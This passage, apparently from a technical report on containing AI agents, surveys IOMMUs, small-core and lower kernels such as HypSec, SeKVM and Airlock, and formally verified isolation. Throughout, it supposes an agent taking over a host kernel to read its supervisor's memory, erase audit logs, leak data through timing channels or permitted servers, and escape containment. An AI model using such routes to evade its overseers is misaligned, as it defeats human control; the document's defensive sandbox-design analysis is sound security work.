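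Once a queue is ready, programs can often use it to send commands to the GPU without calling the kernel each time. Firmware on the card schedules the work and manages parts of the device. An agent may therefore be able to attack that firmware through commands the driver never inspects.

A compromised GPU could use direct memory access to read or overwrite the kernel's memory unless the translation unit between devices and memory stops it. This unit, called an IOMMU, looks up each address a device uses in a table that the host controls, and blocks the access if there is no suitable entry. Let M(d) be the memory that this table lets device d reach, and K the memory that the policy protects from it. The table must satisfy

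M(d) ∩ K = ∅

so that the device can't reach any protected memory.

Peng and colleagues apply this rule strictly in Asterinas, an experimental operating system. Devices start with no access to memory. Drivers can later give them access to selected buffers, but never to memory that holds the kernel's code, stacks or page tables. Asterinas also uses the IOMMU to stop devices from forging interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its work and run specific kernel code.

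An IOMMU does not check the contents of a permitted buffer. It grants access to memory in whole pages, typically of 4 kilobytes, so a permitted page must not contain unrelated secrets. After the kernel removes an entry, the IOMMU may keep using a cached copy until the kernel clears that copy. On some machines, two devices can exchange data through a shared switch without going through the IOMMU, so the operator has to assign both to the same guest or force their traffic through the IOMMU.

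Clearing cached entries takes time, so Asterinas does it less often by keeping a pool of buffers mapped and reusing them. In Peng and colleagues' tests, turning on the IOMMU slowed the Redis database by up to 2.3 per cent and SQLite by up to 8.3 per cent. Those tests used disk and network devices, so the slowdown for a GPU could be different.

With an IOMMU in place, a hypervisor can assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine and let the guest run the driver. A malicious driver can misuse the card but can't access memory outside the guest. The driver is therefore no longer part of the trusted computing base. However, the GPU's firmware may face more hostile input because the guest now controls the device directly.

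Sharing a GPU safely is harder. When several agents take turns, the driver and firmware must keep their data apart, using page tables inside the GPU. Some cards can instead give each agent a fixed portion of their memory and processing units. This reduces what the agents share, but they still depend on the same firmware and may learn something about one another from delays in shared circuits. The IOMMU can't prevent leaks between agents in either case, because the data stays on the card.

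Peng and colleagues treat GPUs as untrusted devices and say that their failures usually stay within the device. That is reasonable when the goal is to protect the kernel's memory, but containing a failure within the GPU does little to protect another customer's prompts if they are stored there.

Data can also remain in the GPU's main memory, or in the smaller memories near its processing units, after the program that used it ends, unless something overwrites it. A reset may not erase all of these memories, and it does not undo a change to firmware in permanent storage. Trusted code on the host has to clear the memories before another agent uses the card, because a malicious guest could skip this step. Cards differ in what a reset clears, so an operator should write a known pattern to memory, reset the card and check what remains.

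If the agent needs a GPU only to run its model, the simplest solution is to keep the GPU out of the sandbox. OpenShell gives the agent a local address for model requests and forwards them to a separate model server. The agent sends text instead of GPU commands, although the server still has to handle that text safely. An agent that trains models or runs other GPU programs needs more direct access to the GPU. NVIDIA leaves control of that access to the platform beneath OpenShell, so the operator has to secure it separately.

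### Small unsafe cores

Programming languages can also limit what a component can do. C lets a faulty program write outside the memory meant for its data. Peng and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 to 70 per cent of vulnerabilities in C system software come from memory errors. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could cause them. But kernels need some operations that the compiler can't check, such as changing page tables, and programmers must mark these as "unsafe".

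The Asterinas kernel confines unsafe Rust to a small framework. The rest of the kernel, including its drivers and file systems, uses only safe Rust and reaches the hardware through functions the framework supplies. All of this code runs in the processor's privileged mode, so the compiler enforces the separation rather than the hardware.

One example is the scheduler, which chooses the next task to run. Linux's scheduler grew from 1,600 lines in 1997 to 27,200 in 2024. Asterinas keeps its scheduler outside the trusted framework, even though running one task on two processors at once could corrupt memory. The framework prevents this by checking that a task isn't already running before starting it. The check took one processor cycle out of 167 in a task-switching test.

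Peng and colleagues compared the trusted share of Asterinas with that of three other Rust kernels. They counted only lines that remained in the finished program. They treated a module as trusted if it contained unsafe code or if another trusted module depended on it.

| Kernel | Total lines | Trusted lines | Trusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterinas | 75,285 | 10,571 | 14.0% |
| Tock | 6,628 | 2,903 | 43.8% |
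| Theseus | 70,468 | 43,978 | 62.4% |
| RedLeaf | 25,992 | 17,182 | 66.1% |

Asterinas has the smallest percentage of trusted code, but Tock, a kernel for small embedded devices, has fewer trusted lines. The percentage can fall because a kernel gains features, without its trusted part becoming safer. The count also leaves out Rust's compiler and standard libraries, which the separation depends on, so part of the trust has moved from drivers to the tools that build them.

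The small core had errors of its own. The developers ran 134 tests of its memory-management code with a tool that detects violations of Rust's rules. The tests covered every unsafe block in that code and 93 per cent of its lines. The developers fixed the errors they found, including one that let two operations change the same record at once, but running every unsafe block doesn't test every order in which operations can occur.

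The 14 per cent figure applies only to memory safety. A file system written in safe Rust can still give an agent the wrong user's file if its permission check contains a mistake. If a containment policy depends on that check, the file system is part of the trusted computing base for file secrecy, even though Peng and colleagues leave it out of theirs. Safe Rust still helps, because a flaw in a network driver written in it is much less likely to give an attacker control of the whole kernel.

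Asterinas supports more than 210 Linux system calls. It performed about as well as Linux in many single-processor tests, but the researchers had turned off Linux's protections against processor flaws, and Asterinas has no such protections. They list no GPU among the devices it supports. For now, Asterinas is more plausible as the kernel of a guest that runs ordinary programs than as a replacement for Linux on a GPU server.

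## Putting a smaller kernel beneath the kernel

Asterinas relies on a compiler to keep its small core separate from the rest of the kernel. An attacker who can run arbitrary instructions in privileged mode doesn't have to obey the compiler's rules, and Linux has no such internal division. A lower kernel limits what this attacker can do by taking final control of memory away from the ordinary kernel.

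### Why enforcement has to move down

The kernel that enforces a sandbox also serves the agent's requests, so the most privileged code reads hostile input. Filters and virtual machines reduce that input but don't remove it, as PwnEscape showed.

By the rule of dependence, an agent that takes over the kernel also controls the supervisor and its log. Putting the agent and the supervisor in one confidential VM doesn't solve this. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that this protects both from the host but not the supervisor from the agent, because they share the VM's kernel.

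A kernel can't reliably defend itself against an attacker who already has its privileges. It can mark its own code as read-only in its page tables, but the attacker can edit those tables or point the processor at different ones. The attacker can also overwrite any routine that checks for tampering. These defences do make an attack more laborious.

Enforcement therefore has to move to a more privileged layer, and that layer has to restrict the kernel above it. *Protecting Cloud Virtual Machines from Hypervisor and Host Operating System Exploits* (Li, Koh and Nieh, 2019) describes a version of KVM that met only the first requirement. On the paper's Arm server, a small part of KVM already ran at EL2, the hypervisor's level, while Linux and the rest of KVM ran at EL1. Linux could still read every virtual machine's memory, so a flaw anywhere in Linux could expose all of them.

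The lower layer must also be less exposed than the kernel it restricts. If it took over the drivers and file systems, it would inherit their flaws and give an attacker even more power.

### What the lower kernel has to control

Li, Koh and Nieh noticed that a hypervisor can do most of its work without access to the data inside virtual machines. Their design, HypSec, divides KVM into a trusted core at EL2 and an untrusted part at EL1 that includes the whole Linux host. The core controls the ownership of each memory page, which processor register contents are exposed, and which memory each device can access.

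The core records whether it, the host or a particular virtual machine owns each page of memory. The host still does the complicated part, which is choosing which free page to give to a virtual machine. The core only checks that the page is available and updates the tables.

Registers need protection because they can hold encryption keys and because one of them determines which instruction runs next. When a virtual machine stops, the core saves its registers in private memory and loads the host's registers before the host runs. It restores the saved values when the virtual machine resumes. If the host needs a value to imitate a device, the core copies only that value to the host.

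The core also controls the IOMMU. Otherwise, a compromised host could use a network card to read a page that the host can't read directly.

Scheduling can stay in the host because the scheduler can choose which virtual machine to run next without reading its registers. When Li, Koh and Nieh built HypSec, the Linux scheduler had more than 20,000 lines of code, over twice the size of their whole trusted core. Drivers and file systems can also stay in the host if each virtual machine encrypts the data it sends and stores. When the host needs to move a virtual machine's memory to disk or to another computer, the core can supply an encrypted copy.

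Starting a machine also takes a lot of code, much of it specific to one hardware model. HypSec keeps its core small by letting Linux do this work and install the core before network services or user programs start. Linux then gives up its higher privilege. Security still depends on Linux being uncompromised up to that point, so a list of trusted components should record that assumption.

A lower kernel can be simpler still if it offers fewer features. *ACE* (Ozga, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for embedded RISC-V processors. The monitor divides memory into protected and ordinary parts once, at start-up. The hypervisor creates a protected virtual machine with a single call, so the monitor never has to handle a half-built one. However, the operator may set aside too much or too little memory, and creating a virtual machine occupies a processor core while the monitor copies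 it. These limitations are reasonable for an industrial controller with a fixed set of programs, but would be awkward on a server that constantly creates and deletes agents.

### How a second-stage page table refuses the host kernel

SeKVM, a later version of HypSec, comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor*. Its trusted core is KCore, and the untrusted part containing Linux is KServ. Suppose the supervisor runs in a protected virtual machine, and page p holds part of its policy. An agent has taken over the host kernel in KServ and tries to read p:

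1. The host kernel adds an entry to its own page table that maps a virtual address to p. This succeeds because the host kernel controls that table.
2. The host kernel tries to read from the virtual address. The processor uses the kernel's table to translate the address to p.
3. The processor then looks up p in the host's second-stage page table. KCore removed that entry when it gave p to the supervisor's virtual machine, so the lookup fails.
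4. The processor stops the read and transfers control to KCore, which rejects it.

The host kernel can't add the missing entry because the second-stage tables are in KCore's memory, which KCore never maps for the host or any virtual machine. It also can't change the registers that select the tables, because only code at EL2 can do that.

The attacker might instead offer p to KCore as a free page for a virtual machine that the agent controls. KCore checks who owns p and rejects the request. The attacker could also tell a network card to copy p, but the IOMMU blocks the copy. Any attempt to reprogram the IOMMU transfers control to KCore again.

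These refusals all follow from one rule. Let S(i) be the set of pages in the second-stage table of party i, which may be the host or a virtual machine. KCore must ensure that

if p ∈ S(i), then owner(p) = i

unless the owner has chosen to share p. Each page has one owner, so the same private page can't appear in two parties' tables. KCore applies a similar rule to the tables for devices.

Most of the difficulty is in changing a page's owner safely. To give a free page to a virtual machine, KCore has to remove it from the host's table, clear any cached copy of the old translation, and add the page to the virtual machine's table. Before returning the page to the host, KCore overwrites its contents.

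HypSec's small core had bugs of this kind. While verifying SeKVM, Li and colleagues found that HypSec did not clear the IOMMU's cached translations after removing a page, so a device might still have been able to use the page. They also found that HypSec could leave a virtual machine's start-up image in the processor's cache without copying it to main memory, so the virtual machine might have started from the wrong contents. These bugs undermined the core's main guarantees, even though security specialists had written it to be small enough to check.

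### CloudVisor, SeKVM and Android's protected KVM

*CloudVisor* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes an early example of a lower kernel. Its monitor, about 5,500 lines of code, runs beneath Xen, a hypervisor then common in cloud computing. Customers previously had to trust Xen itself, its management tools, and a special virtual machine that managed the others. Together these came to about 8.5 million lines in Xen 4.0, twice as many as in Xen 2.0.

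CloudVisor lets Xen read the second-stage tables of its guests but not write to them. Each attempted change causes a fault, and CloudVisor checks who owns the page before making the change. If Xen takes a page back from a running guest, CloudVisor encrypts the contents first. It also encrypts the guests' virtual disks, a job that SeKVM leaves to the guests.

These checks can be slow. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, most programs ran between 0.1 and 16.8 per cent slower than on Xen alone, but a demanding disk test ran up to 54.5 per cent slower. Starting a virtual machine took 33.3 seconds instead of 9.1. In *(Mostly) Exitless VM Protection from Untrusted Hypervisor through Disaggregated Nested Virtualization*, Mi, Li and colleagues later attributed the slowdown in earlier systems to frequent transfers of control out of the virtual machine, especially for disk and network operations. They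 divided their own monitor so that most operations no longer needed such a transfer.

HypSec and SeKVM split KVM itself rather than putting a complete extra hypervisor under it. HypSec was less than 10 per cent slower than ordinary KVM in many application tests, though the slowdown was greater when sending network data. SeKVM performed about as well as HypSec on the Linux version where Li and colleagues could test both.

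Android's protected KVM (pKVM) uses this split on phones. Android's Linux kernel runs at EL1, while a small part of KVM runs at EL2 and controls the second-stage tables. An attacker who takes over Android's kernel therefore can't read the memory of a protected virtual machine. pKVM doesn't protect ordinary apps this way, because they still depend on Android's kernel. Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine uses a similar split on cloud servers.

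| System | Trusted core | What no longer has to be trusted for a protected guest's secrecy and integrity |
|---|---|---|
| CloudVisor | About 5,500 lines | Xen, its management virtual machine and tools |
| HypSec | 8,566 lines | Linux host kernel, most of KVM, and QEMU, the program that imitates devices |
| SeKVM | About 13,900 lines | The same parts as HypSec |
| Android's pKVM | The part of KVM at EL2 | Android's main kernel and its drivers |

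SeKVM's trusted core, KCore, is larger than HypSec's because SeKVM's developers replaced two small encryption libraries with a verified library of 10,100 lines. The rest of KCore has about 3,800 lines. The extra code is probably worth it, since even a short unverified encryption library can contain a serious error.

The savings also depend on the baseline. Li, Koh and Nieh counted 1.86 million lines in the KVM system that HypSec replaced, more than 200 times HypSec's total. But Xen's hypervisor alone had 71,604 lines on the same kind of machine, about eight times HypSec's total. Counting only Xen's hypervisor is fair if the operator disables every feature that lets the management virtual machine read its guests' memory. The core sizes in the table exclude the firmware these systems depend on.

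Li, Koh and Nieh also examined 30 known flaws in Linux and KVM, and judged that HypSec would have protected a virtual machine's data from 25 of them. Four of the other five allowed denial of service, and one let a user take over the guest they were already in. This supports the design, but the researchers chose the flaws themselves and assumed an equivalent version for Intel and AMD processors that they had not built.

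### What has to move into a protected virtual machine

These systems were designed mainly to protect cloud customers from a compromised host. An AI sandbox must instead stop an agent from escaping, so adding a lower kernel does not automatically protect everything in the sandbox's containment policy.

If the coding agent runs in one virtual machine on SeKVM and the supervisor runs in another, the supervisor's memory and keys stay safe even if the agent takes over the host kernel. The developer's other files are exposed if they are stored unencrypted on a disk that the host kernel controls. Network isolation also fails, because the host kernel can send packets through the network card without the supervisor's approval.

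The builder has to move these resources as well. The developer's private files can go into another protected virtual machine with an encrypted disk. The supervisor's virtual machine can control the network card directly, or a firewall on another machine can limit traffic. The record of the agent's actions needs a copy off the host because a compromised host can destroy an encrypted file it can't read.

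If the host kernel still enforces any property in the policy, it stays in the trusted computing base for that property.

### Separate confidential VMs for the agent and supervisor

Airlock uses confidential VMs to separate the supervisor from both the agent and the host. AMD, Intel and Arm each have their own technology for confidential VMs, and Airlock uses Arm's. Arm calls these VMs realms. Firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) acts as a lower kernel and controls the realms' second-stage tables. The host hypervisor supplies memory and schedules the realms but can't read their private memory or registers.

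Abdollahi and colleagues put the agent in one confidential VM and OpenShell's supervisor in another. The agent's VM has no usable disk or network card of its own. It can open connections and files only through two simulated devices that the supervisor's VM operates.

Confidential VMs normally rely on the host to run simulated devices. Airlock avoids this by giving the two VMs a 32-megabyte area of shared memory that only they can access. Before the RMM creates this area, it checks that each VM's communication policy identifies the other by a hash of its initial contents. It then removes any memory that the agent's VM shares with the host and forbids further sharing. Nobody can change the communication policies while the VMs run, so an agent that takes over its own kernel can't create another shared-memory channel.

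The VMs also need to signal that new data is waiting. The host usually delivers these signals, and it could forge or block them. Abdollahi and colleagues added 629 lines to the RMM so that it delivers the signals itself. The RMM reserves a place for them in the processor's interrupt hardware and clears it before the host runs. The median round trip for a signal fell from 38.5 microseconds to 9.9. The 629 lines are in addition to two earlier changes to the RMM that supply the shared memory and communication policies.

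Airlock keeps its audit log outside the supervisor's VM in case that VM itself fails. Software in the VM sends records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a service that accepts new entries but does not change old ones. The agent can't open a new encrypted web connection until the service has stored a record of it. File records can wait up to about two seconds before being sent, so an attacker who took over the VM could erase the last few seconds of them but could not rewrite older entries. This protection depends on trusting the ledger service, but enforcing network and file rules does not.

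### What Airlock's tests measured

The researchers had no access to a commercial processor with Arm's confidential VM technology. They used a software emulator to check that Airlock worked and a small Arm board to measure its speed. The board lacked the hardware checks that protect confidential VMs, so they imitated the separate execution environment in software. The speed results are therefore approximate, and the experiment could not test whether real hardware would keep an attacker out.

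The researchers ran 12 agent tasks six times in each arrangement. The mean time per task rose 7 per cent, from 85.7 seconds to 91.4. Waiting for a remote model took up more than 70 per cent of that time. Local work took 33 per cent longer, rising from 15.5 seconds to 20.7.

Some of the difference was due to chance, because the agent did not take the same number of steps in every run. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4 per cent sooner with Airlock, where the agent took fewer steps on average. The baseline also ran inside a confidential VM, with the agent and supervisor together, so the 7 per cent figure measures the overhead of separating them, not the full overhead of moving from an ordinary container to Airlock.

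Throughput over sockets, the connections programs use to exchange data, was 51 to 70 per cent lower than between two processes in one confidential VM, but still reached 4.1 to 13.5 gigabits per second. That is enough for most exchanges with a model, but the loss could matter to an agent that moves large datasets. Small messages took slightly less time than before. Most file operations lost at most 14 per cent of their speed, although throughput fell by 35 per cent when a program waited for each small write to be saved to disk.

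Those figures exclude the outside audit log. The log delayed each new encrypted web connection by another 259 milliseconds on average and raised the mean task time by another 4 per cent, to 95 seconds. For an agent that handles private data, a delay of about ten seconds on a task lasting a minute and a half seems acceptable.

### How small Airlock's trusted part really is

Abdollahi and colleagues aimed to build isolation with a small trusted computing base. For the network and file rules, Airlock removes the host kernel, the host hypervisor and the agent's own kernel from that base. But the supervisor's VM runs Linux 6.12, which the researchers correctly list as trusted.

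A full Linux kernel brings back much of the code that a lower kernel is supposed to exclude. In the test system, the supervisor's kernel operated the network card and disk directly and contained a file system and network software. A flaw in any of these could give an attacker the access keys and the power to change the policy. The agent may be able to reach some of this code by contacting a permitted server that returns malformed packets.

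The agent can also send data to that kernel more directly, because Airlock uses vhost by default for the queues that carry the agent's socket data. A builder who wants the smallest privileged part should turn vhost off, even if that reduces speed somewhat.

Of the roughly 12,600 lines that Airlock adds or changes, at least 9,400 run in the trusted firmware or the supervisor's VM. That is small compared with Linux, but about 15 times the 629 lines added to the RMM. The count excludes OpenShell's existing supervisor.

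Airlock has a better claim to a small attack surface, because the agent can't make ordinary system calls to the supervisor's kernel and reaches it through two devices instead of the full range of services a host offers. This should make a successful attack harder, though nobody has counted how much code the agent can still reach. Builders could reduce the trusted code further by removing unused drivers and features from the supervisor's Linux, or by replacing it with a smaller kernel that supports only the supervisor's work.

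Airlock has a small lower kernel but not a small trusted computing base. This is still better than running the supervisor on the same host kernel that the agent attacks, because Airlock's Linux kernel does fewer jobs, serves fewer programs and can stay in place when the host fails.

### Does another layer make failure more likely?

An extra layer adds code, and code has flaws. This can weaken the sandbox if an attacker can break the policy through either layer, but not if the attacker has to break both.

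Suppose the upper kernel has a 0.30 chance of failing during an attack, and the lower kernel has a 0.02 chance. These figures are only illustrative. If the failures are independent and either one is enough to break the policy, the chance of a breach is

1 − (1 − 0.30)(1 − 0.02) = 0.314

If the attacker needs both failures, the chance is

0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006

Adding a lower kernel makes private files slightly less safe if the upper kernel still controls them. An attacker can already reach those files by taking over the upper kernel. With the lower kernel added, the attacker can also reach them by taking over that kernel, because it can override the upper one.

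The second result applies to the supervisor's memory if the lower kernel protects it and the agent must take over the upper kernel before it can attack the lower one. A breach is then 50 times less likely than with the upper kernel alone. A cautious builder can assume that the upper kernel has already failed, which puts the chance of a breach at 0.02, still much lower than the 0.30 for the upper kernel alone.

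Airlock's Linux kernel needs its own term in this calculation. If the kernel in the supervisor's VM had a 0.10 chance of failing and the RMM had a 0.02 chance, the chance that at least one failed would be

1 − (1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.02) = 0.118

That is almost six times the figure for the RMM alone. This chance is also invented, but it shows how a large kernel above a small one can account for most of the remaining risk.

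The objection about extra code therefore holds unless the builder uses the new layer to take away the old kernel's authority. Before accepting the layer, a reviewer should ask which parts of the policy would still be enforced if an attacker fully controlled the kernel above it.

### Why two layers may fail together

The two kernels' chances of failure can't simply be multiplied, because the failures are not independent. An agent that can find and exploit a flaw in the upper kernel is more likely than an average attacker to do the same in the lower one. Both kernels also depend on the same processor, so a processor flaw could defeat them together. In HypSec, the trusted core and the Linux host are parts of one signed file, so someone who tampered with the build could change both.

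Airlock's two VMs both run Linux 6.12, so the same flaw may exist in the agent's kernel and the supervisor's kernel. The agent can't always exploit it in both, because a flaw in an ordinary system call may be out of reach through Airlock's devices. A flaw in code that handles shared queues or network packets could be more dangerous. Using different kernels would reduce this risk, but the operator would have to keep both up to date.

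If the upper kernel's illustrative chance of failure is 0.30 and the lower kernel's is 0.02, the chance that both fail is at most 0.02. It reaches this limit if the upper kernel fails every time the lower one does. If half of the lower kernel's failures come from a processor flaw that breaks both layers, and the other failures are independent, the chance that both fail is about 0.013, more than twice the original estimate of 0.006.

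A second layer is still useful under these assumptions, but how useful depends on whether the two layers have different causes of failure as well as separate code. Another copy of the same kernel beneath the first would protect the system much less than a small program that does a different job.

### What a lower kernel can't prevent

A lower kernel can't stop an agent from misusing what the policy allows, for example by sending private data to a permitted server. Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly exclude misuse of authorised services from Airlock's guarantees.

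The agent may also leak information without reading forbidden memory or opening a forbidden connection. In Airlock, the agent's VM still contacts the host when it uses certain simulated device settings, so an agent cooperating with the host could hide a message in the values it sends or in their timing. CloudVisor, HypSec and SeKVM don't protect against leaks through timing and shared processor resources either. Airlock's guarantees also exclude physical attacks on the machine.

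A compromised host can still deny service because it schedules the virtual machines. It can stop the supervisor from running, refuse to deliver its disk requests or destroy its stored data. Moving scheduling and storage into the lower kernel would make that kernel much larger, so these designs leave both to the host despite the risk.

A sandbox can keep the agent contained even if the supervisor stops. In Airlock, the agent then loses its permitted file and network access, because the policy allows no other route. Builders should check that every restriction also blocks access when the supervisor fails. A firewall that lets traffic through when the supervisor doesn't respond would turn a denial of service into a breach.

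A stopped supervisor also can't raise an alarm. Airlock's audit software writes an entry to the outside ledger every ten seconds even when the agent is idle, so another machine can detect when the entries stop. That machine needs a way to cut the host's network connection or power, because a compromised host may ignore a command to shut the agent down.

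## Proving the lower kernel correct

People can miss errors even in a small core, as they did in HypSec, and tests cover only the cases somebody ran. A machine-checked proof covers every case that its model of the machine can represent. People or, more recently, AI agents write a mathematical argument that the kernel's code has some property, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step.

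### From code to specification

Most kernel proofs have two stages. The first shows that the code follows a specification, which describes exactly what each operation should do but not how. The second shows that any system following the specification isolates its guests from each other.

Consider an operation that gives a free page of memory to a guest. The specification can be short: if page p has no owner, guest i becomes its owner and its contents become zero; otherwise nothing changes and the caller gets an error. The code also has to take locks, edit page tables and clear cached translations. Let α be the function that turns a full state of the machine into the simpler state that the specification describes. The code refines the specification if

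whenever the code takes the machine from c to c′, the specification allows a step from α(c) to α(c′).

Chaining these steps together shows that every run of the code matches a run that the specification allows, a property called functional correctness. So if the specification never allows a page to have two owners, the running kernel never does either.

### Integrity and confidentiality with two guests

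Suppose an agent runs in guest A, and its supervisor runs in guest B with an access key in its memory. Integrity means that nothing the kernel does on A's behalf changes B's private state:

private_B(step_A(s)) = private_B(s)

This is Rushby's second equation for the red and black compartments with new names.

Confidentiality is harder to define, because reading a secret leaves no mark on it. The usual definition, noninterference, compares two possible states of the machine. Let view_A(s) be everything A can observe in state s, including its memory, its registers and the replies to its requests. Every step must satisfy

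if view_A(s) = view_A(t), then view_A(step(s)) = view_A(step(t))

so that two states A can't tell apart stay that way.

Let s and t be identical except that B's key is 0 in s and 1 in t. B then frees the page that holds the key, and the kernel allocates that page to A. If the kernel doesn't overwrite the page first, A reads 0 in one case and 1 in the other, so the condition fails and the key has leaked to A. If the kernel first overwrites the page with zeros, A reads zeros in both cases.

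A can also learn something without reading B's memory. If A asks for another page and the kernel refuses because the machine is full, the refusal reveals how much memory other guests are using. Designers often accept such leaks and write them into the theorem as exceptions, called declassification. Broad enough exceptions would permit almost any leak, so anyone relying on a confidentiality proof should read them carefully.

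Functional correctness doesn't guarantee confidentiality by itself. Suppose the specification lets the kernel return any error number when a request fails. Code that returns B's key to A as the error number follows the specification and still leaks the key. To rule this out, the specification must be exact about everything A can see, or the code needs a separate proof of confidentiality.

### seL4

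The roughly 9,000-line seL4 microkernel was the first complete general-purpose kernel with a machine-checked proof of functional correctness, according to *PROMISE* (2026), which describes a system for generating proofs. The first version of the proof, announced in 2009, took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. AWS's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that this version was about a quarter of a million lines long, which is about 28 lines for each line of the kernel, and that the proof is now much longer.

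The original proof connected the kernel's C code to its specification. The project later extended it to integrity and confidentiality, using noninterference. It also added a check on the compiled program, because a proof about source code may not hold for the compiled program if the compiler mistranslates the source. Tools compare each compiled function with the meaning that the proof gives to its C source. If the two agree, any compiler bugs did not change that function's behaviour.

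The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, the hand-written assembly code and the handling of cached translations were correct. HypSec had a bug in its handling of cached translations, so that isn't a trivial assumption. The proofs also apply only to particular processors and build settings, and some configurations with a proof of functional correctness have no proof of the stronger properties. A builder has to compare the exact build with the project's list of verified configurations, because turning on an option outside that list, such as support for several processor cores, can produce a kernel that is still called seL4 but has no proof.

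AWS reports that seL4's developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of the code. They still test the unverified parts and some assumptions that nobody can express formally.

### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has put a proved lower kernel into commercial use. Its Nitro Hypervisor, introduced in 2017, kept customers' virtual machines apart but also contained device drivers, business logic and other features specific to AWS. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that these additional features made the hypervisor hard to verify, and that it had not been designed for verification.

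AWS moved the isolation work into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which runs beneath the rest of the hypervisor. The hypervisor still creates virtual machines, allocates resources and decides which guest runs next, but it now runs with less privilege and must call the engine to perform any operation that touches a guest's state. The engine checks each request first. Mulligan's announcement of the project, *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025), notes that the engine controls the second-stage page tables. Amazon Science traces this division of work back to Rushby's separation kernel.

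The engineers wrote the engine in μRust, a restricted form of Rust without features such as dynamic dispatch, in which the program chooses at run time which version of a function to call. They then defined the meaning of μRust in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that seL4's developers also used.

Each function has a contract. Its precondition describes the states in which other code may call the function, and its postcondition describes the required result. The proof works backwards from that result to compute the weakest precondition, which is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees the result. For an addition x + y, the weakest precondition is that the sum fits in the available space. The engineers then prove that the contract's precondition implies the weakest one. Their contracts also require every function to finish, so a successful proof rules out endless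 loops, crashes and memory errors.

In an example from Amazon Science, a guest's virtual processor sends the engine a request to switch itself on. The processor must already be on to send the request, so the engine returns the error "AlreadyOn" and leaves everything else unchanged. The specification is long, mainly because it has to state that nothing else changes and that the request has passed several earlier checks.

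To prove integrity and confidentiality, the engineers use a simpler specification that treats each request from the hypervisor as one indivisible step. They connect this specification to the detailed contracts by refinement and prove confidentiality by noninterference, with exceptions for permitted flows of information. They prove the engine's locks correct separately, using two other tools.

The engine became generally available in June 2026 with AWS's Graviton5 processors, where it is always on. Mulligan put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and Amazon Science put them at 330,000 at the launch. The figures are compatible because the engineers kept extending the proof in the meantime. Neither figure includes the engine's own code.

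AWS claims to have the first formally verified hypervisor "deployed in a commercial cloud environment". The claim depends on that qualifier, because Columbia Engineering (2021) had already described SeKVM, a research system, as the first formally verified system for cloud computing.

### What the engine's proof covers

Mulligan wrote that the engine behaved as specified for "all operations", but later accounts are narrower. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof covers the requests that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues say it covers the core requests for managing virtual machines, guest power management, various utility requests and part of the handling of aborts (faults such as a failed memory access). They say the proof will expand to PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller. The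 later accounts are a better guide for builders because they are more specific and come from the same project.

Device management is a significant gap in the proof. PCI is the standard connection for network cards, fast disks and GPUs, and a flaw in the code that assigns these devices could expose another guest's memory even if every proved operation worked perfectly. AWS also tests the engine, so the unproved code is checked, but only by ordinary methods.

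The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Saidi refers readers to an AWS whitepaper for the full assumptions. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, calls that paper "open for public review".

Outsiders can't yet inspect everything they would need to check the claim. At the launch, Saidi said that AWS planned to make the source code and proofs available to third parties. The only independent review that Wilson lists is an architecture review of the Nitro System and its programming interfaces by the security company NCC Group (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). It began in late 2022, long before AWS announced the engine.

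AWS has published AutoCorrode, the general toolkit it used for the proofs. It also offered a tutorial at PLDI, a programming-languages conference, with exercises taken from the engine's verification. Both help outsiders understand the method, but neither is an audit of the engine.

InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* says the engine provides a stronger guarantee for untrusted agent code than any competing cloud instance. That may be right for the operations the proof covers, but for now customers have to trust that AWS has proved the right theorem and that it applies to the program running on AWS's servers.

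If an agent and its supervisor run in separate Graviton5 instances, the proof supports the claim that the agent can't read the supervisor's memory by exploiting the covered operations. The rest of the containment policy depends on other code.

### A kernel proof written by AI agents

The work required for proof has been a good reason to keep lower kernels tiny or leave them unproved. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) provide the best evidence so far that AI can reduce this work. They used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. xv6 isn't a lower kernel, but it has a file system, runs on several processor cores and was not written for verification.

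The work took 102 days, including the time spent developing a new framework for reasoning about hardware. It produced about 1.6 million lines of code for the proof assistant Rocq. Agents wrote about 1.27 million of these lines, and other tools generated the rest. The two researchers designed the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

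The theorem is about the kernel's compiled bytes rather than its source code, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. In one place, GCC replaced a division by 360 with a shift and a multiplication by a 64-bit constant, and the proof had to show that this gives the right answer.

Part of the proof deals with arbitrary programs, as an AI sandbox must. It starts from an invariant, a condition that must remain true: the processor is in user mode, the program's page table contains only the program's own memory, and any fault or system call leads to the kernel's handler. The proof shows that after every possible instruction, either the invariant still holds or control has passed to the handler. By induction, this covers programs of any length. The researchers unexpectedly found an instruction that lets an ordinary program put the processor to sleep. It is harmless because the next timer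 interrupt returns control to the kernel.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich also added a simple sandbox and proved that a program inside it can't change any files except through ones already open when it started. They did not prove noninterference, so a program might still learn another process's secrets. They also did not prove that the system keeps making progress.

The proof uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. One kernel bug could make the processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program after loading a new one.

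If both researchers worked full time for all 102 days, their labour came to a little over half a person-year, compared with about 20 person-years for the first seL4 proof. This comparison makes the agents look better than they should, because it leaves out the cost of running them and because the researchers could build on existing proof tools and an existing RISC-V model. But the xv6 proof also covers a file system and multiple cores, which the first seL4 proof did not. The labour needed has probably fallen a great deal, but one project isn't enough to tell by how much.

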